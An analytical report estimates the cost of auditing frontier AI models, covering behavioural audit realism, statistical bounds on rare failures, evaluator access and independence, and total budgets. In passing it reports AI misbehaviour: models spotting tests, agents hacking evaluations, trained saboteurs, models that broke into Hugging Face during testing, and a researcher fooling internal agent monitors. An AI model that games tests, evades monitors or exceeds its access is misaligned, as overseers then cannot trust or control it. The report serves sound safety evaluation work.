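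The extra money made the audits more realistic, but all four models could still usually spot them. It also changed what the audits found, because a crude scenario can hide some problems and exaggerate others. In basic audits, Sonnet 4.6 often refused because the auditor more or less announced that it wanted something harmful. In the refined audits, the auditor placed the harm inside routine work or built up to it gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with it more often. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the refined audits. Much of its bad behaviour in basic audits consisted of drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, which it took when the scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to contact. The refined audits never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns internally instead.

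Refinement also made audits stray from what the researcher wanted to test. The judge's score for how well an audit followed its seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and by less for the other models. The gains in realism remained when Ahlqvist and colleagues looked only at audits that had stayed on topic.

A developer could spend the same money on longer audits. When Ahlqvist and colleagues allowed 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches of the conversation, an audit cost $25 to $44. The worst branch contained more concerning behaviour than a refined audit, but it was much less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for refined audits of the same scenarios. Longer audits are therefore better for finding as much bad behaviour as possible, and refined audits are better for checking whether good behaviour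 is genuine. Ahlqvist and colleagues think current models rarely game their tests, which favours longer audits for now.

Other ways to improve realism take less compute. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible actions, and researchers reworked the seed instructions by hand. Together these changes reduced voiced suspicion by a median of 47% on Claude models. They could not remove every clue, because some tests need an unusual situation, such as giving the model access to secrets. They also made some opportunities for bad behaviour so subtle that the target missed them.

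Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code for coding audits (*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*). This raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, a bigger gain than refinement achieved on any of the four models above, though the audits were different. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. It seems that realism matters a lot for some kinds of behaviour and little for others, and a developer can only find out which by running both the more and less realistic versions of an audit.

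### How many audits developers run

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and also has a larger internal version of the tool. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports about 2,300 investigations per model, based on about 1,150 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each investigated every scenario once, so that Anthropic could check whether a model goes easy on itself. Anthropic found no sign that it does. To compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models, Anthropic ran another 362 investigations per model with the public version of Petri.

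At $1.53 each, 2,300 basic audits would cost about $3,500. The actual cost must be much higher, because one of Anthropic's investigations can contain dozens of conversations, and in some the target uses a real computer. At $44 each, the highest average cost of the 235-turn audits, 2,300 audits would cost about $100,000, or 0.02% of a $500 million training run. If Mythos Preview cost ten times as much to run, the total would still be only 0.2%.

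These audits are good at comparing models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had the best results up to that time on its internal audit, and later found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse. Comparing average scores does not require finding every rare failure, so a few thousand investigations can be enough.

### People and fine-tuning

Prices for human red-teaming are hard to find, but a person's time soon costs more than the compute. If a reviewer earns $100 an hour and needs ten minutes to read a transcript, reading it costs about $17, over ten times as much as a basic audit, and reading 2,300 transcripts costs about $38,000. People therefore usually read only the transcripts that the judge scores worst.

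People may still be essential for interpreting what the auditor finds. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person worked with an automated auditor to examine five models. Together they identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and five models is a small sample.

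Auditors also fine-tune copies of a model to draw out abilities that it hides or refuses to use. For instance, they can train a copy on good answers to dangerous questions, then repeat the capability evaluation on it. The training takes little compute. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual rule, which is about $11 of rented chip time at 30% utilisation, or $67 at 5%. Training the activation oracle for Llama 3.3 70B, a comparable job, cost about $180. Auditors may need dozens of attempts with different data and settings, and reinforcement learning would take more compute. Repeating the evaluation on each copy probably costs more than the training, since a large hacking test costs thousands of dollars.

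### What a clean result shows

Suppose that a model fails each test with probability p, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A failure rate high enough to make this chance less than 5% would very probably have shown itself. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

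If a model never fails in n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. The same calculation works for any event not yet observed. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that train on their own answers, applies it to maths problems that a model failed to solve in 128 attempts. The model might still solve such a problem in up to 2.3% of attempts, which is almost exactly 3 ÷ 128.

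If none of the 2,300 investigations of a model had found a certain failure, the bound would be 0.13%, or about one in 770. This assumes that two investigations of the same scenario are independent tests. If they always gave the same result, there would be only 1,150 independent tests, and the bound would be 0.26%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day. If a popular model receives a billion queries a day and the average conversation contains five queries, it has 200 million conversations a day. The table shows how many tests it takes to rule out a given failure rate per conversation, and how often the model would fail at that rate.

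| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without failure | Cost at $1 a test | Cost at $25 a test | Failures at that rate in 200 million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,000 | $75,000 | 200,000 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $3 million | $75 million | 200 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $3 billion | $75 billion | one every five days |

Ruling out a rate of one in a million with $25 tests would cost 15% as much as a $500 million training run. Ruling out one in a billion would cost six times as much as that run even with $1 tests.

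A developer would have to plan for somewhat more tests than the table shows. Even if the true failure rate were one in 10 million, a tenth of the one-in-a-million target, there would be a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3 million tests. A single failure raises the bound from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million tests to support the same claim. The bound for a clean result also rises, from 3 ÷ n to 3.75 ÷ n, if the judge recognises only 80% of failures. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 1,000, people will have to read about 3,000 false alarms from 3 million tests.

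### Use and harm set the number

The number of tests a developer needs can be written as

n ≈ 3 × U ÷ F

where U is the number of conversations the model will have and F is the number of failures the developer is willing to accept. The cost of training does not appear. It matters only indirectly, because a model that was expensive to train is usually also expensive to run.

Two models that cost the same to train can need different numbers of tests. Suppose one has 200 million conversations a day, or 73 billion a year. If the developer accepts 73,000 rude answers a year, 3 million tests are enough. The other works only inside a company, where it has 10,000 conversations a day, or 3.65 million a year. But it controls important systems, and the company wants to expect no more than one serious failure a year. That takes 11 million tests, even though this model is used far less.

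For the popular model, the same standard would take 219 billion tests. Under the formula, a developer who accepts only one failure needs three times as many tests as there will be real conversations. Brute-force testing is therefore not a sensible way to rule out a failure that must never happen, however large the audit budget.

A developer can run fewer tests by testing only conversations in which the failure could occur. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is about making a weapon, and 3,000 tests show that the model gives real help in at most one in 1,000 of those. The overall rate is then at most one in 10 million. Showing this with ordinary conversations would take 30 million tests. The method works only if the developer knows how common the dangerous conversations are and if the tests resemble them. Both are easier to determine for a model already in use than for a new one.

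### Extrapolating from the worst queries

The same query may get a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time, because a model's output is partly random. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for a small sample of queries and use the highest values to forecast the maximum in a much larger set.

They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

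ψ = −log(−log p)

A result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the top scores should follow a simple pattern. If S is the fraction of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

log S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of N queries, they extend the line to S = 1 ÷ N, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

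The method was tested on queries asking Claude models for instructions to make dangerous substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model seem safer than it is.

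For most of these forecasts, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out answers that give the same help in other words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each query, and the forecasts remained accurate. At 100 answers each, 900 queries need 90,000 answers, so the saving in compute is smaller than the saving in queries suggests.

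Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the sample. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line a thousand times further than that. Jones and colleagues expect that to work, but running a billion queries to check it would be too expensive. The line also rests on only ten data points, so one unusual query can tilt it.

### Making failures more common on purpose

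Importance sampling deliberately makes a rare event more common, then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made an unsafe copy of a model by steering its activations. They sampled k answers from the copy, had a judge mark the harmful ones and calculated

estimate = (1 ÷ k) × Σ h × (P ÷ Q)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, P is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and Q is the probability that the unsafe copy would. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

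On five small open models, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force for similar accuracy. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples and no failures, the 3 ÷ n bound would be 0.6%, or 60 times as high. If a 10-to-20-fold saving also held for rates of one in a million, the number of tests needed would fall from 3 million to between 150,000 and 300,000.

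The same experiments show why one answer per request is poor evidence. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers to each, it had complied at least once with 74%. The ranking of models also changed. Llama 3.1 8B complied with fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but with more after about 1,000 answers to each.

Importance sampling needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of closed models usually lack. Also, if the original model fails in a way that the unsafe copy almost never does, the sample will probably miss that failure, and the estimate will be too low with no sign of the error. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the copy with the original model. They could check their estimates only down to rates of about one in 10,000, because their brute-force comparison used 10,000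 answers per request. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of five in a trillion, and deserve much less trust. The experiments also left out long conversations and models that reason before answering.

### Estimating failures from activations

A model might fail only when it sees a secret phrase that no tester will guess. Methods that must find a failure before they can estimate its rate will usually estimate zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the extreme case of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Wu and Hilton hope to use a model's activations to estimate the probability of harmful behaviour in a similar way.

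The method runs the model on n random inputs and records the activations just before the output. It splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial activations, and the estimate is the fraction of them that would produce the unwanted output. With 65,536 runs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect rates near one in a billion. The combinations are realistic only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be independent.

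Wu and Hilton tested this method on outputs with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It beat ordinary sampling, but two importance sampling methods that searched for suitable inputs did better. The test made all the methods look better than they would in a real audit, because the researchers adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known failure rates, and a real auditor would not know those rates.

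Without that adjustment, the search methods often return exactly zero for the rarest outputs, according to Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They also found that combining activations tends to give estimates that are too high. Their own method approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a set of typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the unwanted output, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each stage, nine stages reach a rate of one in a billion:

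0.1 × 0.1 × … × 0.1 = 0.1⁹

The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average, but individual ones varied more. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more than overestimates, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures may well therefore prefer the older method. The new method also depends on a simplified model of which activations are typical, and errors in that model caused some serious underestimates.

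These methods are still far from practical use. Both papers used models with one to four layers and studied only the next token, while a dangerous plan might take thousands of tokens. Wu and Hilton's experiments also used strings of randomly chosen tokens as inputs. Nobody has shown that activations can give a reliable failure rate for a frontier model.

### Searching for failures

Most red-teaming searches for failures rather than estimating how often they occur. An attacker changes the prompt repeatedly, learning from each attempt, until something goes wrong. Petri's auditor does this when it rewinds a conversation. This method finds failures with much less compute than random testing, and one clear failure is enough to prove that a problem exists.

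Using a better attacker may help more than running additional tests. Anthropic found Mythos Preview far more effective as an investigator than earlier models, with more realistic scenarios and more surprising findings. The choice of attacker also depends on price. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the difference between the options was large, they were right 79% of the time.

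Search results are hard to turn into a failure rate. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss common ones because it searches in the wrong place. The 3 ÷ n bound doesn't fix this, because the attacker chose the attempts and each one depends on the last. If 2,300 investigations find nothing, the developer knows only that this auditor found nothing with these scenarios, and a stronger attacker could still succeed.

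### Tests drawn from the wrong situations

Every method above depends on tests that resemble real use. Suppose that a fraction s of real conversations are of a kind that the tests never include. The model might fail in all of them, so after n clean tests the highest plausible failure rate is

(1 − s) × 3 ÷ n + s

More tests reduce only the first term. If 0.1% of real conversations are unlike anything in the tests, the developer cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, even with a billion tests.

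Small differences in wording can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. The original estimate may have been accurate, but it was nearly useless for predicting how Phi-4 would respond to the same request in other words.

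A model that recognises tests makes this problem worse. If it behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, then s could be close to 100%, and neither forecasting nor importance sampling would help. A failure found in an artificial scenario is also hard to interpret. Anthropic notes that a striking transcript matters only if a similar situation could arise in real use and the model would behave the same way there.

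Past conversations are probably the best source of realistic tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in which a new model continues real conversations with the identifying details removed. The model classifies these conversations as likely tests about as often as it does conversations in real use. These tests don't cover attackers who change their methods after release, or requests that people never thought to make of the old model.

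## People, time and access

A large hacking test may need only $7,800 of compute, but an outside evaluator can still fail to finish it before the model's release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported complaints from such evaluators in July 2026. Some said they got days instead of weeks to study a model. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and they soon hit the developer's limit on how much text it would process, so they couldn't run large tests.

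### What fits into five days

The number of tokens each tester can use is

tokens per tester = limit per minute × 1,440 × days ÷ number of testers

Suppose the limit is 1 million tokens per minute and four testers share the connection equally for five days. Each can process 1.8 billion tokens, enough for 36 hacking attempts of 50 million tokens each. The test priced earlier has 780 attempts totaling 39 billion tokens, which would take one tester 108 days at this rate. Real tests would go somewhat faster, because many attempts end early and some providers don't count stored text toward the limit. But even with a limit ten times as high, a tester could process less than half of those tokens in five days.

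At AISI's maximum of $60 per attempt, the 36 attempts would cost about $2,200, so an evaluator with a $1 million compute grant would still have nearly all of it left on release day.

A higher limit helps little with the longest tasks, because the model takes so long to generate its output. If an attempt uses a billion tokens, a tenth of them output, and the model generates 50 tokens per second, the attempt takes 23 days. The agent could finish sooner by dividing the work among several copies of itself, but not every task can be divided this way.

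People also need time to check the results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes apparently successful runs on long tasks in which the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Reading 780 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 130 hours, so an evaluator with a five-day window would need three or four people reading full time. Ten minutes is probably too little for a hacking attempt that ran to millions of tokens.

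Even with more time just before release, evaluators would miss anything that goes wrong earlier. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. To catch such problems, an evaluator needs access during training, which a compute grant does not provide.

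### Secret flaws and skilled people

Good test material can cost far more than the compute to run the test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices and a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

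If each of 78 tasks used a different flaw, the flaws would cost $3.9 million to $7.8 million, or 500 to 1,000 times as much as the $7,800 of compute. An evaluator could reuse the tasks on several models, but only until the details became public and entered training data. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws. That would be cheaper, but the evaluator would have no known answers to score against, and the model might break into real systems during the test, as happened with Hugging Face.

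Human baselines are another expense. To say that a model can do a 20-hour task, an evaluator needs to know that skilled people take about 20 hours, ideally from having several of them try it. Evaluators seldom publish what they pay for this. At $100 an hour, three attempts at a 20-hour task would cost $6,000. METR has begun to study what work would be like with models that can do 200-hour tasks. At the same rate, one person's attempt at a task that long would cost $20,000 and take five weeks of full-time work.

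Evaluators can collect baselines in advance and reuse them, so collecting them need not use up the days before a release. But when tasks are too easy for new models, evaluators have to replace them with longer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

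Expert graders are similarly expensive. If a person needed 30 hours to grade each PaperBench attempt, at $100 an hour, grading all 20 papers would cost $60,000, compared with about $1,300 for the language model grader. Most evaluators will accept a less accurate grader to save that much, but people still have to grade a sample to find out how inaccurate it is.

### What evaluators have to spend

AISI has one of the larger public budgets. DSIT, the British ministry it belongs to, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. In October 2026, the government promised another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money covers the same four years, AISI will have about £90 million a year.

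AISI's US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with much less money. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in the 2024 spending agreement, but that figure is too old to be a reliable estimate of its current budget.

METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. According to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), METR has about 35 employees, so this is about $2 million per employee. Hiring may therefore limit METR more than money does. Apollo Research doesn't appear to publish its budget.

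The table compares these sums with the $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on R&D compute in 2025. It also includes an agreement between Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture, which will evaluate Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this over five years.

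| Source of money | Amount | Compared with $9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, planned yearly budget before the October increase | £60 million (about $80 million) | 0.9% |
| AISI, yearly budget if the increase covers four years | £90 million (about $121 million) | 1.3% |
| METR, commitments raised in six months | $71 million | 0.8% |
| Anthropic and Accenture, yearly average | at least $400 million | 4.4% |

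These budgets pay for salaries, offices and research as well as tests, and they cover models from several developers. They are still large compared with the cost of compute for the tests described so far. AISI could run the $7,800 hacking test 100 times for about 1% of its planned yearly budget. But building a new set of 78 tasks from unpublished flaws for each model would use up a good part of that budget.

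### What a few people with access can find

METR's work inside Anthropic shows that an audit can achieve a lot with very little compute. In early 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes. A current model that has to reason in writing would therefore find the same attacks much harder. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year including overheads, three weeks cost about $23,000.

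METR repeated the exercise at OpenAI later in the year, with one of its own employees and one from Redwood Research, and again found new vulnerabilities in three weeks. An evaluator with only public access to the models could not have done this work with any amount of compute, because the monitoring systems are inside the companies.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had one month with the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says the depth of its access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

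### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They use the company's equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

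OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | risks from the company's models and practices | six people, using Anthropic's equipment and offices |
| Accenture at Anthropic | red-teaming, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
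| Apollo Research at OpenAI | whether models work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | six people for four months; OpenAI supplies compute |
| METR at OpenAI | misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within the agreed access and resources |
| Transluce at OpenAI | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks without payment; OpenAI covers compute |
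| Goodfire at OpenAI | model internals during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The team described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would cost about $800,000 for its four months, at $400,000 per person per year. That is 100 times the compute cost of the hacking test.

The OpenAI agreements give narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff may see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and must ask OpenAI for anything more. They cannot publish results about internal models, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research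 can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but still sees progress in OpenAI voluntarily choosing credible assessors.

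### Who can end the audit

When a developer pays an evaluator or supplies its compute, the evaluator has a reason to keep the developer happy. Payment is probably the more serious problem. Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and now receives money from Anthropic to evaluate it. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding but says neither exists yet. Anthropic aims to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026.

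METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, which Gyges considers a financial tie because they can be worth millions of dollars. The tie seems fairly weak for tests of released models, since METR could pay for the hacking test at AISI's maximum price, $46,800, with less than 0.1% of its recent commitments. But unreleased models have no price list, and an evaluator that falls out with the developer cannot buy access from anyone else.

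Auditors depend on AI companies for access even if no money changes hands. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He attributes short testing windows and limited connections to the same problem.

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, its team is tiny compared with Anthropic's workforce, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through a RAND Corporation grant, to donors who have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that they meant the money for METR. The strongest point is that Anthropic can end the arrangement, since the same would apply to any evaluator without legal powers. METR has published findings that embarrass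 developers, which is evidence that it isn't captive to them, but none is known to have stopped a major release.

Other nonprofits have similar ties. Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies going public. Evaluators could therefore get larger budgets if the companies they examine do well.

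Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose rules that other industries already use. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The paper also calls for paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies, and for rapidly increasing the number of auditors. Several of its contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they have experience of the problem and also a stake in that growth.

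Redactions limit what the public learns even from a well-placed evaluator. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where they would most want to check it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a developer allocates its compute, which would let the auditors calculate the share that goes to auditing from internal records instead of outside estimates. But Anthropic lists compute among the information it considers commercially sensitive, so an evaluator working in its offices might learn the figure and be unable to publish it.

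## The total bill for auditing one model

At the prices given above, auditing a 2026 frontier model would cost between $310,000 and $166 million, or 0.06% to 33% of the cost of the final training run. Most of that range comes from the number of feature dictionaries. All other expenses, including salaries, come to about 0.3% of the run's cost in a mid-range audit and 5% in an expensive one.

### The two models

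Training Gemma 2 9B took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost $480,000 at 50% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

The frontier model's training compute is harder to estimate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. It also mentions leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Grok 4 is probably still the best available stand-in, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the $500 million price assumed in earlier comparisons.

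This training cost may well be too low. An older Epoch AI study found that the cost of final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a trend that would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. If the run cost $1.2 billion and the audit cost stayed the same, every percentage below for the frontier model would be divided by 2.4.

For both models, dictionary training costs the same per FLOP as training the model. Staff cost $400,000 per person per year. One set of capability tests is 78 tasks with ten attempts at each, like the hacking test priced earlier. The line for fine-tuned copies covers fine-tuning each copy and running one set of tests on it.

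### Gemma 2 9B

Running Gemma 2 9B takes 18 billion FLOP per token, which costs about 20 cents per million tokens at 5% utilisation. The auditor model accounts for most of the price of a behavioural audit, so the table uses $1 for a basic audit and $24 for a refined one. These figures are close to the lowest prices for the four models that Ahlqvist and colleagues tested.

| | Low | Middle | High |
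|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | one: $50 (0.01%) | one per layer: $2,100 (0.4%) | the Gemma Scope suite: $73,000 (15%) |
| Capability evaluations | one set, 2.5 million tokens per attempt: $390 (0.08%) | one set, 50 million tokens per attempt: $7,900 (1.6%) | five sets, 50 million tokens per attempt: $39,000 (8%) |
| Behavioural audits | 170 basic: $170 (0.04%) | 2,300 basic: $2,300 (0.5%) | 2,300 refined: $55,000 (11%) |
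| Fine-tuned copies, tested at 2.5 million tokens per attempt | one: $400 (0.08%) | 10: $4,000 (0.8%) | 30: $12,000 (2.5%) |
| All compute | $1,000 (0.2%) | $16,300 (3.4%) | $179,000 (37%) |
| Staff | one person, three weeks: $23,000 (5%) | one person, six months: $200,000 (42%) | six people, four months: $800,000 (167%) |
| Total | $24,000 (5%) | $216,000 (45%) | $979,000 (204%) |
| Total as a share of R&D compute | 0.5% | 4.5% | 20% |

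The last row assumes that the final run was 10% of the R&D compute behind the model, roughly OpenAI's figure for 2024.

People cost more than compute in all three audits, and in the high one they cost more than training the model did. Hardly any developer would pay that much to audit a model this small unless it hoped to learn something useful for other models. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope for research, because the high cost of a comprehensive suite was holding back researchers outside industry. The suite's 15% therefore went to building a research resource, which includes dictionaries for two other Gemma models.

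The middle capability evaluation costs 1.6% as much as training but uses only 0.16% as many FLOP, because tests are assumed to run at low utilisation. The 1.6% figure is probably too high, because it assumes that every attempt uses its whole budget and that the software recomputes all the text at every step.

### A frontier model

Nobody outside the companies knows how many layers a 2026 frontier model has or how wide they are. This estimate assumes 100 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide like GPT-3's. It also assumes that each dictionary matches the biggest one OpenAI trained for GPT-4, which had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Training one dictionary then takes 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.02% of the compute used for the final run. The high audit copies Gemma Scope's design, with five versions of the dictionary at each of three sites in every layer, for a total of 1,500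 dictionaries.

Capability tests cost $10 per attempt (AISI's average), $60 (its maximum) or $1,200 (for an attempt that uses a billion tokens). The low audit tests its fine-tuned copy at $10 per attempt, and the other two test theirs at $60. Behavioural audits cost $1.53, $44 or $440, where $440 is a guess for a model ten times as expensive to run. The high audit's staff costs also include $7.8 million for 78 unpublished software flaws.

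| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | one: $94,000 (0.02%) | 100: $9.4 million (1.9%) | 1,500: $141 million (28%) |
| Capability evaluations | one set at $10 per attempt: $7,800 (0.002%) | five sets at $60: $234,000 (0.05%) | five sets at $1,200: $4.7 million (0.9%) |
| Behavioural audits | 170 at $1.53: $260 (0.0001%) | 2,300 at $44: $100,000 (0.02%) | 2,300 at $440: $1 million (0.2%) |
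| Fine-tuned copies | one: $8,000 (0.002%) | 10: $470,000 (0.09%) | 30: $1.4 million (0.3%) |
| All compute | $110,000 (0.02%) | $10.2 million (2%) | $148 million (30%) |
| Staff and test material | one person, six months: $200,000 (0.04%) | six people, four months: $800,000 (0.2%) | 50 people, six months, and the flaws: $17.8 million (3.6%) |
| Total | $310,000 (0.06%) | $11 million (2.2%) | $166 million (33%) |
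| Total as a share of R&D compute | 0.006% | 0.2% | 3.3% |

This total leaves out the welfare assessment and the section on users' experiences in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, neither of which has a published compute figure. It also leaves out human baselines and storage. Storage could be a serious obstacle. At four bytes per number, 40 billion activations of this width fill about 2 petabytes, so saving them for all 300 sites would take 590 petabytes, over five times what Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2.

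A developer could avoid most of the storage by training the dictionaries while the model runs. Lieberum and colleagues say this would be better for someone who already knew the right training settings. They stored the activations so they could try different penalties and retrain dictionaries whenever they liked.

The dictionary estimate could also be much too high. If sparse kernels reduced it by the full factor of six, 1,500 dictionaries would cost $23.5 million and the high total would fall to about 10% of the final run. But a model twice as wide would double the cost of every dictionary.

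### The same bill against R&D compute

The last row of the frontier table is again based on final runs making up 10% of R&D compute. For a company like MiniMax, where Denain and Wu put final runs at 22.6%, the middle audit would be 0.5% of R&D compute and the high one 7.5%. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can copy what already works and skip many of the experiments. If so, such a company has less R&D compute for each final run, and the same audit is a larger share of it. Their evidence for this is weak, since Z.ai is also behind the frontier and its percentage is close to OpenAI's.

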